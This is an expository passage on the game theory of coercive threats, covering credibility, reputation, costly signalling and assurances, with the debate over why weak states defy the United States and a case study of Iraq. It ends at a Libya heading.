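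Schelling's example of a driver and an armed hitchhiker shows why intermediate risks matter. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window. The threat can work because driving faster gradually raises the chance of a fatal crash. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and no lower speed would frighten the hitchhiker. The risk must also be small enough for the driver to bear while the hitchhiker decides, because the crash may come before he has time to comply.

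Slantchev calculates how large the risk of war should be in an invented crisis. A challenger has made a demand. If the defender gives in, the challenger gets 10 and the defender gets −10. If the defender resists and the challenger backs down, the payoffs are reversed. If the challenger presses on, war breaks out with probability w, and otherwise the defender gives in. In a war, the defender and a weak challenger would each lose 15, while a tough challenger would lose only 5.

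- A tough challenger presses on whatever w is.
- A weak challenger expects 10 − 25w from pressing on and −10 from backing down, so it backs down only if w is above 0.8.
- The defender doesn't know which kind it faces. If it puts the probability of a tough challenger at x, it prefers resisting to giving in only if w is below 4(1−x)/x.

Suppose x is 0.83. The defender will then accept a risk of war of at most about 0.82, so it won't threaten certain war. But it can resist with a risk of 0.81, which is still enough to make a weak challenger back down. A defender that could threaten only certain war would resist if x were below 0.80, so being able to choose the risk helps only slightly in this case, raising that limit to 0.83.

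A threatener that could always prevent a disaster would have trouble frightening anyone by risking one. Schelling attributes much of the danger in a real crisis to governments deciding with incomplete information and under the influence of whoever happens to be present. A better informed and better organised threatener has less of this disorder to exploit, but it could build a device that creates a similar risk. Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day, may start a total war on any spin, and can't be stopped until the other side complies. The threatener would still have to convince the other side that it couldn't stop the box, which is the same difficulty as with the spare pumps.

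### Staking a reputation

A threatener may also carry out a costly threat because others are watching. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to think of all its future accidents. A union that deals with many employers has the same advantage over an employer that deals with one union. Secret negotiations make this kind of commitment harder because others must be able to see what happened.

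Suppose n dependants each pay the threatener t per period, and they will all stop paying for good if it ever lets a refusal go unpunished. One of them refuses. Punishing it costs c now and preserves payments of nt in every later period. Discounted by δ, as in the blackmail example, those payments are worth δnt + δ²nt + δ³nt and so on, which adds up to δnt/(1−δ). Punishing is therefore worthwhile if

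c ≤ δnt/(1−δ).

If ten towns each pay the supplier 20 a year more than the old price and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1,800. The supplier would be willing to lose up to 1,800 to punish a single refusal, and a year's cut-off costs it only 10. Greater capability helps by letting the supplier serve more towns, which gives it more payments to protect even if each town depends on it no more than before.

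This is consistent with Shavell and Spier's finding that a threatener gets nothing from a costly threat it can carry out only once. Suppose the supplier punishes a town by permanently destroying the only pipeline to it. The supplier then loses 10 a year forever, worth 100 now, and can get nothing more from that town. If the punishment keeps nine other towns paying 20 each a year, their future payments are worth 1,620, so the supplier comes out ahead. If it has no other towns, it loses 100 and gains nothing. In the formula, n must therefore count only the towns that could still pay after the punishment.

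A reputation can support a threat when the condition holds, but it won't necessarily do so. As with repeated stoppages against a single town, there is another equilibrium, with the same costs and the same number of towns, in which no town pays more and the supplier never punishes. The towns would not treat a cut-off as evidence of what the supplier will do next, so the supplier would gain nothing by it.

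Slantchev adds that a reputation works only if the parties care enough about the future, expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time, and think that conduct in one dispute predicts conduct in another. He considers all three conditions hard to meet. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into small ones. Donors rarely cut off foreign aid completely, because that hurts both sides, but they can reduce it slightly after each small misuse of funds. After a few such cuts, the recipient has seen how the donor responds, and neither side has lost much.

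### The chain-store paradox

A known last round destroys a reputation of this kind. Selten illustrated this with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out the example in detail. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If the competitor enters, the chain store can accept the entry, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

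Backward induction works here as it did for a supplier that could stop only ten times. The chain store would not fight in the twentieth town because it has no later competitors to deter, so it would not fight in any earlier town either. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain store earns 40.

Selten called this a paradox because he thought that a sensible store would fight. Trockel calculates that if the store fought the first seven entrants and this scared off the next nine, it would earn 45 from those nine alone, more than it would get by accepting everyone. A competitor who had watched seven price wars might well hesitate to rely on a proof that the store would never fight.

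The usual solution is to make the competitors slightly unsure what kind of store they face. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes a small chance that the chain store is "strong", meaning that it profits from a price war. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) assumes a small chance that the store can only fight. In both models, an ordinary store has reason to fight early entrants, because each price war makes later competitors think it more likely that the store is strong or can only fight. The early competitors foresee this and stay out. Deterrence breaks down only near the end, when too few competitors remain for an ordinary store to gain much by protecting its reputation.

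Trockel accepts this explanation for real markets, but he wants one that works even if everyone knows the store is ordinary. He argues that the store might as well choose its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered, since the choice matters only if the competitor has. If the competitor then has to decide without knowing the store's choice, fear of a price war can be part of a consistent equilibrium. The argument's weakness is that it leaves out the moment when the store faces an actual entrant and can still change its mind, as it can in Selten's game.

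### Threats combined with payments

In the chain-store game a competitor either enters or stays out, so a very small doubt may change nothing. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, let the threatener also ask for money or offer it. The threatener meets targets one at a time, and each target knows what happened to the earlier ones. With a small probability p, the threatener is "tough" and punishes every refusal.

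To apply their formulas to the supplier, suppose it visits several towns in turn and can cut off each for one year, at a cost of 10 to itself and 45 to the town. Let p be the probability that the supplier is tough. An ordinary supplier would not punish the last town, so that town pays 45p, its expected loss from meeting a tough one. If the town before it refuses, an ordinary supplier can either let the refusal pass, after which the last town will pay nothing, or spend 10 on punishment to keep the payment of 45p. It is sure to punish if p is at least 22 per cent. With three towns left, counting the one that has just refused, 4 per cent is enough, because there are two later payments to protect. With six left, about 1 chance in 4,000 is enough, and an ordinary supplier can demand the full 45 from the first of them.

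The threatener still collects something when the doubt is smaller. If p is 1 per cent and only two towns are left, the first pays about 2 and the second about 0.45. Two targets are therefore enough to make a reputation profitable, whereas in the Kreps and Wilson model a smaller doubt requires a longer series of targets. Dal Bó and colleagues describe only one equilibrium of their game, though, and allow that there may be others.

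The same threat can make a bribe cheaper. In one example, a lobby wants favours from ten officials in turn. Each would normally want 3, but the lobby can inflict a loss of 1.3 at a cost of 1 to itself, so it pays each of the first six only 1.7. As the series nears its end, the threat becomes less certain and the price of a favour rises again.

Dal Bó and colleagues also apply the model to a legal dispute over whether defendants who paid nothing and were convicted should get new trials if the judge took bribes from others. The law professor Ian Ayres argued that they should, because such a judge has reason to sentence them too harshly so that later defendants will pay. Judge Richard Posner doubted that a bribed judge would do this. The model supports Ayres, even for a judge who has little time left in office or little reputation for toughness. Ayres pointed out that Thomas Maloney, a judge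 found to have extorted money from defendants, had sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County, Illinois. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Maloney gave harsher sentences to defendants who refused to pay.

### Who can hold out longer

In their 1984 article "Threat Power in Sequential Games", Steven Brams and Marek Hessel define a player as having threat power if it can credibly threaten an outcome that is bad for both sides now in order to get its way in later play. They assume that this player can endure the bad outcome longer than the other can. They use only each player's ranking of the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

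The supplier's dispute fits this form if we add a deposit of 5, which the town pays to accept the higher price and the supplier keeps even if it then cuts off supply. Each cell lists the supplier's rank first.

| | Town accepts the higher price | Town refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier delivers** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Supplier cuts off** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

In a single play, the supplier does better by delivering and the town does better by refusing, regardless of what the other does. The outcome is delivery at the old price, which the supplier ranks 3 and the town ranks 4.

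If the supplier has threat power, it can announce that it will cut off the town for as long as the town refuses. The town then gets at most 2 by holding out, but it gets 3 by accepting. The supplier also prefers acceptance to a continued cut-off, so supply resumes at the higher price. If the town has threat power instead, it can go on refusing through the cut-off. The supplier then has to choose between 1 and 3, so it goes back to delivering at the old price.

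The result therefore depends on which side can bear the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell longer. Neither the ranks nor the annual losses of 10 for the supplier and 45 for the town show which side that is. A town with full reservoirs might outlast a supplier with large debts. Brams and Hessel take as given which side can hold out longer, but in a real dispute each side has to judge the other's endurance from the outside, and each has reason to exaggerate its own.

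## What a cheap threat shows about resolve

A supplier that loses nothing by stopping can make a credible threat to stop. The town may believe the threat and still refuse, because it expects the supplier to start again soon. The town then has to judge the supplier's resolve, meaning how much the supplier is willing to bear to get its way. A threat may be a poor guide to resolve when the party making it would lose little by carrying it out.

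Suppose another buyer will pay slightly more than the town does, but for only one month's water. If the town refuses to pay 20 more for the year, any supplier will cut off the town's water for that month. A half-hearted supplier will then resume at the old price, because keeping the water off for the other eleven months would cost it 9. A determined supplier will keep the water off all year, because its customers elsewhere will pay it a total of 40 more if it holds out here.

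The town would lose nearly 4 if the water stopped for a month, and another 41 if it stayed off all year. If the town thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the supplier is determined, it expects to lose about 14 by refusing and 20 by paying. It therefore refuses, even though it is certain that the supplier will stop the water for a month. It would pay only if it thought the chance that the supplier was determined was above 39 per cent.

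### Costly signals

To show the town that it is determined, a supplier has to do something that a half-hearted supplier would lose too much by copying. Simply saying that it is determined doesn't help, because a half-hearted supplier could say the same. Economists call this costly signalling, an idea Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain how job applicants use education to prove their ability.

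In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to signal its resolve. It can sink costs, which means spending money now that it won't get back whatever happens. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat that voters will punish her for dropping.

The supplier could sink costs by publicly burning 25. A half-hearted supplier would not burn 25 to gain 20. A determined one would, because cutting off the town would cost it nearly 30, the extra 20 plus most of its ordinary profit of 10. The town can work out that a supplier who burns 25 is determined, so it pays.

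Schelling's house buyer committed himself by making a bet. If the supplier likewise had to forfeit 25 for resuming at the old price, even a half-hearted supplier would keep the water off all year. The supplier forfeits nothing if the town pays, but if the town refuses anyway, both sides are stuck with a year-long stoppage.

Fearon finds a similar trade-off in his model. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war. They never bluff by sending either signal and then doing nothing when challenged. Fearon finds it puzzling that real governments don't always behave this way.

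Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army does both things at once. The state pays for the mobilisation whatever happens, and its better chance of winning makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. In his model, two states spend m₁ and m₂ on their forces. If neither gains an advantage by striking first, the second state wins a war with probability m₂/(m₁ + m₂). Once it has mobilised, it prefers fighting to backing down if

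v × m₂/(m₁ + m₂) > c,

where v is what the disputed territory is worth to it and c is the cost of fighting. The money already spent doesn't count as a cost here, because it is gone either way, but it does raise the chance of winning.

Suppose the territory is worth 60, fighting costs 30, and the rival has spent 10 on mobilising. A state that spends 5 has one chance in three of winning, worth 20, so it would back down if the rival resisted. A state that spends 20 has two chances in three, worth 40, so it would fight. Counting the 20 it spent, it would expect to end up 10 worse off by fighting and 20 worse off by backing down. It would have done better never to mobilise, but it may have hoped that the rival would give way. Slantchev finds that some states bluff in this model, and that keeping the peace can take larger forces than the states would use in a war.

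In his book *Military Threats*, Slantchev concludes that states can't coerce one another cheaply by military means. A token force persuades nobody, and rich and powerful states may have to mobilise far more than the dispute seems to warrant.

### The argument of *Cheap Threats*

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Cheap Threats* (2016), uses costly signalling to explain why weak states so often defy the United States. Her argument concerns compellent threats, which demand that the target change what it is already doing. Deterrent threats, by contrast, warn it not to start something. The argument runs as follows:

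- The United States carries out its compellent threats, so a target that refuses can expect at least some bombing.
- Since the end of the Cold War, the United States has risked little by making such threats and paid relatively little to carry them out. It relies on volunteers, contractors, air power and drones, shares the burden with allies, and borrows the money.
- An American government that cares deeply about a dispute and one that hardly cares would therefore both make the threat, and both would strike if the target refused.
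- The target can't tell from the threat, or even from the first strikes, which government it faces.
- It expects the Americans to give up when going on becomes expensive, so it holds out.

The town reasons the same way about the month's stop. Pfundstein Chamberlain concludes that only threats costly both to make and to carry out will persuade targets to yield before the bombing starts. Her doctoral thesis, *Credibility is Not Enough*, supports the argument with a formal model in which strongly and weakly motivated governments often act the same way early in a crisis.

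She also collected American compellent threats from 1945 to 2007. The United States made them more often after the Cold War, and they worked less often.

Libya in 2011 is one of Pfundstein Chamberlain's main cases. The United States and its allies threatened to use force unless Muammar Qaddafi stopped attacking his opponents. President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops, and the allies fought entirely from the air. Qaddafi held out. She argues that he expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". He was wrong, and lost power and his life within the year, but her theory requires only that he had reason to take the gamble.

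Iraq fits her theory less well. Saddam Hussein's resistance in 1991 agrees with it, but he also resisted in 2003, when the United States would have to sacrifice more to carry out its threat. The thesis uses captured Iraqi records to investigate why.

### Is cheap force the problem?

In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser doubts both the evidence and the reasoning. American threats in the dataset succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, but there are only eleven cases from the first period and eight from the second. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

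Sechser also thinks that Pfundstein Chamberlain counted three Cold War threats as successes too generously.

- In May 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. He spoke to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who denied passing the message on. China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
- In 1970, American ships moved into the Mediterranean during Syria's invasion of Jordan. Sechser says that their purpose was to keep the Soviet Union out, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks.
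- In December 1972, the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam then signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out the threat to get the signature.

If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent and the difference between the periods almost disappears. Sechser claims only that the cases are too ambiguous to prove that American threats used to work better, not that all three were clear failures.

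Sechser objects that a target has no obvious reason to doubt the staying power of a country for which force is cheap. He argues that force is not cheap enough for the United States. Bombing costs it little, but a long ground war or occupation still costs a great deal. In Libya, he says, the United States was never willing to bear those costs, and Qaddafi knew it. Sechser therefore disagrees with Pfundstein Chamberlain's view that American threats reveal too little about American resolve, and thinks they reveal too much.

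The supplier's case supports Sechser on this point. If the other buyer would take a whole year's water, even a half-hearted supplier would keep the town cut off. The town would face a certain loss of 45, so it would pay. Stopping the water for a month fails to persuade the town because, although that month costs the supplier little, continuing for the next eleven would be expensive.

Pfundstein Chamberlain can reply that she never treated all war as cheap. In *Cheap Threats Has Arrived*, a blog post introducing the book, she writes that targets expect the United States to give up when the costs of continuing become too high. This brings her close to Sechser's view that force isn't cheap enough. They still disagree about whether a determined American government could convince targets of its determination. Obama's statement about ground troops does not settle this, because his government was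 not determined to fight a long war.

Her remedy, a threat that is costlier to carry out, also has a drawback, because the town fears it less. Suppose that stopping at all would cost the supplier an extra 25 by damaging the pumps. A half-hearted supplier would then not stop even for a day, so if the water did stop, the town would know that the supplier was determined, and would pay. But until the water stops, the town has only heard the threat. It now expects to lose nothing if the supplier is half-hearted, so its expected loss from refusing falls from 14 to 11.

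Losing little by carrying out a threat is therefore different from losing little by signalling. A threatener gives up whatever it puts into a signal before the target answers, but bears the losses from carrying out the threat only if the target refuses. Schelling's man with the explosives loses nothing by making his threat but would die carrying it out. A threatener would rather take the loss beforehand and lose little by following through, like the plaintiff who made his lawsuit credible by paying his lawyer in advance.

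Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such advance spending "reducible costs", because the threatener recovers some of the money's value if it carries out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. This reduced the harm the United States would suffer in a war, though it did not improve his chances of winning one. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties, shortly before Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. Pfundstein Chamberlain treats the crisis as a success for costly threats, but the American threat may have been believable partly because such preparations made it less harmful for the United States to carry out.

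Quek tested the idea on 1,707 American adults, who read about an unnamed country threatening war over territory. The description gave the cost of the signal as 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A reducible cost of 2 was enough to make people think the country more likely to carry out its threat, but a sunk cost had that effect only at 10. The result supports the view that a low execution cost makes a threat believable. Quek did not ask how long the country would go on fighting, so the result does not show whether a low execution cost also makes the threatener seem likely to give up early.

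### How often strong states' threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) is the largest relevant collection. It covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats between states already fighting each other and demands to accept something the threatener had already seized. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand.

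| Threats | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

The stronger side's threats succeeded less often, whether strength is measured by spending or by nuclear weapons. Threats accompanied by shows of force succeeded more often, as costly signalling theory predicts, though states may simply make more effort in disputes they care about. Democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time and other states 42.1 per cent, which fits poorly with the idea that democratic leaders make more credible threats because their voters punish them for backing down. Sechser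 warns that these simple comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases.

In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun looks only at crises between the United States and much weaker states, and counts 30 between 1950 and 2011. In 23 of them, American leaders chose coercion (threats, limited force, or both) over simply taking what they wanted. Threats alone failed in 13 of 19 cases. The United States still achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises, because limited force or outright war sometimes succeeded where threats had not.

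Haun thinks many threats fail because they demand too much. A state that expects to win a war easily will accept only a settlement that gives it a great deal. But a weak state is unlikely to give up its homeland, or its leader to give up power, to avoid an attack the state might survive. In March 2003, President George W. Bush demanded that Saddam leave Iraq. Saddam had good reason to refuse, whatever he thought of American resolve, which may explain why a costlier threat did no better than the one in 1991. Sechser instead attributes the poor record of strong states to their targets' fear that giving in will invite further demands.

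Some threateners also want the target to refuse. By January 1991, Haun writes, the White House feared that Saddam would withdraw from Kuwait with his army intact. President George H. W. Bush later gave him 48 hours to leave, a deadline that would have forced him to abandon heavy weapons and prepared defences. Sechser keeps insincere threats in his data because the target often can't recognise them at the time. A failed threat in these counts may therefore be one that the target disbelieved, one that it believed but considered too harmful to obey, or one that the threatener hoped it would reject.

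The counts also depend on judgement. Haun attributes Syria's withdrawal in 1970, one of the three successes that Sechser rejects, to Israeli and American pressure together with Jordan's defence.

### Threats that nobody needs to make

Sechser's data can't show how often weak states give way before anyone threatens them. If a small country drops a plan because it knows what its powerful neighbour would do, there is no demand to record. A dataset of crises may also miss a threat that works at once, because no crisis follows.

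In an invented example, a strong power has disputes with 100 weak states. Seventy give way as soon as they see what it wants. It threatens the other 30, and 11 of them yield. Its threats have a recorded success rate of 37 per cent, although it gets its way in 81 disputes. A weaker power in the same position sees only ten states give way without a threat. It threatens the other 90, and 54 yield. Its recorded success rate is 60 per cent, although it gets its way in only 64 disputes. These rates are close to those in Sechser's data, so the data don't show that military strength makes a state less able to coerce others.

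Sechser takes up a similar argument by Fearon about deterrence. Most potential attackers expect a state to defend its close allies, so they leave those allies alone. Those that start a crisis anyway are unusually determined. Deterrence may therefore fail more often in recorded crises over close allies than in crises over other countries, even though alliances prevent many attacks.

The same problem affects the comparison of American threats during and after the Cold War. A lower success rate after 1991 could mean that targets had come to doubt American resolve. It could also mean that the governments more willing to yield had stopped resisting, so the United States was left threatening the stubborn ones.

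### Threatening to withhold

All of these figures concern military threats, so they don't show how often suppliers get their way by threatening to stop. The reasoning about resolve still applies to suppliers, but the costs of withholding build up differently from those of attacking. An air campaign costs much less than an occupation, so a state's willingness to bomb is weak evidence that it will finish a war. A supplier that keeps the water off only has to continue what it is already doing, and unless it runs short of other buyers or cash, the fiftieth week will cost it about as much as the first.

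A supplier that loses nothing by stopping supply for a week may therefore need little resolve to stop it for a year. Sechser cites the political scientist Amy Zegart's argument that drones make American threats more credible because the United States loses little by continuing to use them. Whether or not that argument holds for war, it applies well to a supplier that can sell its whole output elsewhere.

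The town should therefore find out how long the supplier could withhold water and what it has done to prepare. If the supplier has signed a year's contract with a second buyer, to take effect if the town refuses, it has given something up in advance so that it would lose little money during a long stoppage. This is better evidence of resolve than burning money, because it changes what the supplier would do after a refusal. If the supplier has arranged to sell only a month's water, the town can expect it to return after about a month.

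## The promise to stop once the demand is met

So far the town has assumed that the water will keep running if it pays. If it thinks the supplier may cut it off anyway, it has less reason to pay, however firmly it believes the threat. Schelling's example is the warning "One more step and I shoot", which gives a person no reason to stand still if he expects to be shot either way. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, quotes the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that people whip him whether he tells the truth, lies or keeps quiet, and who goes on saying what he likes.

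### Comparing two risks

Suppose the supplier wants the extra 20 in advance. Let r be the probability that it cuts off supply if the town refuses, and q the probability that it does so even though the town has paid. The town gets 70 or 25 if it refuses, and 50 or 5 if it pays, depending on whether the water stops. On average, it therefore expects

70 − 45r from refusing, and 50 − 45q from paying.

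Paying is better if 45(r − q) is more than 20, so r must exceed q by at least 44 percentage points. In general, if a demand costs the target D and the threatened harm would cost it H, the target should comply only if

(r − q) × H > D.

| Chance of a cut-off after refusal (r) | Chance of a cut-off after payment (q) | Town expects from refusing | Town expects from paying | Town's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
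| 70% | 10% | 38.5 | 45.5 | Pay |
| 100% | 10% | 25 | 45.5 | Pay |
| 100% | 60% | 25 | 23 | Refuse |

In the last row the town is certain that the supplier will punish a refusal, but it still refuses. The supplier does better in the first row, where the town only partly believes the threat. A larger H helps the supplier because the town will then accept the demand at a larger q, but no amount of harm is enough to make it comply if r and q are equal.

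Conditions that weaken a threat often strengthen the assurance that the threatener will stop once its demand is met. When the supplier would lose 10 by cutting off the water, the town did not believe the threat, but it also had no reason to fear a cut-off after paying. When the supplier found another buyer at 35, the threat became credible, but the town could also reasonably fear that the supplier would take an advance payment and sell the water elsewhere. Pauly calls this kind of trade-off the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a threatener takes to strengthen its threat tend to weaken its promise. He thinks scholars have neglected it because they assumed that nobody would accept a loss to punish a target that had already given in.

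### Why threateners punish targets that comply

Some threateners never intend to stop. Japan, for example, kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. When Cambodia seized an American ship in 1975, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release.

A threatener may also attach one punishment to several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced pressure both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Pauly finds that its leaders saw no point in signing the treaty because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue.

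A threatener that means to keep its promise can still lose control of the punishment. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry, but his Native allies, who had come for plunder and had no other pay, attacked the British as they left. Carelessly designed devices for binding a threatener to its threat can also lead to the punishment of those who comply. If a supplier pays its manager a bonus for every cut-off, and not only for those that follow a refusal, he has a reason to cut off a town that has paid.

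Finally, the target may reveal something by complying. A government that admits to a secret weapons programme may convince its enemies that it is hiding others.

Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), gives an example from crime. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers, and the hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. They made little effort to unlock the files, and after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others presumably had copies of their files or didn't think them worth the money, so distrust can't be the only reason so few paid. But the victims can hardly have doubted that the hackers could harm them, since their files were already locked.

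### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that military power raises both r and q. A state that would probably win a war is more willing to fight if the target refuses (r) and to make new demands if the target gives in (q). Their theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. But once the state is almost certain to carry out its threat, r has little room to rise, so more power may reduce the state's chances of getting its way.

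Cebul and colleagues' remedy is a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by keeping the bargains it has forced on others and asking for nothing more. This record is evidence that the state's aims are limited, and the state has a reason to protect it because it may want to coerce someone else later. They expect the state's threats to remain as credible as before, since it can punish every refusal and still leave alone those who comply.

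They tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of 1,028 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. American experts took this to mean China would harass American forces in the East China Sea.

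The researchers varied two details at random. Either China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. And China had made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands, which it had since either kept or pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Respondents then answered three questions as if they were advising the government:

- Would China carry out its threat if the United States refused? (five-point scale)
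- Would China still challenge American forces later if the United States gave in? (five-point scale, which the researchers reversed to measure trust in China's assurance)
- How should the United States respond? (four options, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs)

| Effect on | China had the stronger forces | China had kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 | about 0 |
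| Belief in China's assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

All the effects in the table except the one near zero are statistically significant. Cebul and colleagues also express the last effect as a percentage, finding that China's record of restraint made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. These changes are modest, and China's record with Vietnam explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in respondents' trust in its assurance. But respondents had read about only one past episode, and a longer record might have a larger effect.

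Greater Chinese power made respondents more willing to give in. It strengthened the threat about twice as much as it weakened the assurance. The experiment supports the claim that power weakens assurances, but it doesn't show a case where greater power made coercion less effective overall. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more credible. They suggest that the result could reverse where the threat is already highly credible, but they did not test such a case.

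Ordinary citizens may also think less carefully than officials about an opponent's next move, but Cebul and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers. A harder problem is that the survey put Americans in the position of the target. The United States might have the weaker forces in one region, but it was not at China's mercy, so the survey is an imperfect guide to how a small state would see a great power.

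### Refusing now to discourage the next demand

A target may also worry that giving in will earn it a reputation for yielding. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states resist partly to avoid this reputation, which would invite more demands.

Suppose the town thinks that if it pays 20 now, the supplier will see it as an easy target and charge another 30 in later years, but that refusing would prevent this. Paying then costs the town 50, while a cut-off costs it 45, so it refuses. A supplier that understood this could ask for less than 15, or give the town something worth more than 5 in return for the 20. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the later losses their target fears and to offer too little compensation. If the supplier guessed that the town feared losing only another 10 later, it would ask for the full 20 and be surprised by the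 refusal.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models the target's reasoning across two successive disputes, each over something worth 1 that the target holds. If the target refuses a demand, the two sides go to war, and we can suppose the coercer wins half the time. A tough target would lose 0.1 by fighting and a weak one 0.3, and the coercer doesn't know which it faces.

- With only one dispute, a tough target expects 0.4 from war, so it will give up as much as 0.6. A weak target expects 0.2, so it will give up as much as 0.8.
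- Now suppose a second dispute may follow, and that this prospect makes the later prize worth 0.8 today. A weak target that gives in to a large first demand has shown that it is weak, and the coercer will demand 0.8 next time. If it fights, the coercer takes it for tough and demands only 0.6.
- Fighting therefore saves the weak target 0.2 later, worth 0.16 now. It will give up no more than 0.64 in the first dispute, instead of 0.8.

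The coercer has to lower its first demand by 0.16, to 0.64, for a weak target to accept. A tough target will still fight rather than accept 0.64. If war would cost the coercer 0.1, it takes that risk whenever it thinks the target is less than 50 per cent likely to be tough. If the coercer were stronger, so that war would cost it 0.05 and cost the target 0.15 if tough or 0.45 if weak, it would take the risk whenever that likelihood was below 60 per cent. Here a stronger coercer provokes more refusals without misjudging anything, because it gains more from a bold demand and loses less in a war.

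Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and moved little from his original terms because he thought the Finns would not dare to fight. They fought for more than three months and gave up more land than he had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation. A target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does and would rather keep what it has for as long as it can, even if it has no hope that its resistance will discourage anyone.

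This explanation works only if the target expects later demands to bring back the harm it would be paying to avoid. If the supplier will charge the town another 30 later whether or not it pays now, the 30 makes no difference to the choice, and the town should pay 20 to save 45. But refusing could make sense if the town expects the supplier to keep raising the price until the town can no longer pay, and then to cut it off.

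*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Both explanations predict this. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the target thought its answer would change the threatener's later behaviour, and governments rarely record that.

### Iraq

American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, and Pauly uses them to follow Iraq's decisions after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq faced sanctions and demands that it give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had destroyed them by 1992 but did not admit everything it had done. When a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995, the government handed over boxes of hidden documents. The Central Intelligence Agency later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean,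 but at the time it made the inspectors more suspicious.

In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam was recorded telling his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in 1998, apparently because he believed that sanctions would continue either way.

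By 2002 the threat was invasion. President George W. Bush said in April that he had decided that Saddam had to go. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, that war was coming whatever either of them did. The next month Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but said in private that American troops would go in even if he left. If r and q were both close to 1, Saddam had nothing to gain by complying.

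Yet Iraq had let the inspectors return in November 2002, which Pauly counts as a failure of his theory. The inequality can explain Iraq's decision. Iraq had already disarmed, so it had little to lose from inspections, and when D is small, even a slight chance of avoiding war makes complying worthwhile.

Saddam's final refusal is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Haun points out, such a demand may be too large to accept. Cebul and colleagues also mention evidence that he expected other great powers to restrain the United States. He may therefore have doubted the threat too, as targets are expected to do when the country threatening them can use force with little sacrifice.

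### Libya

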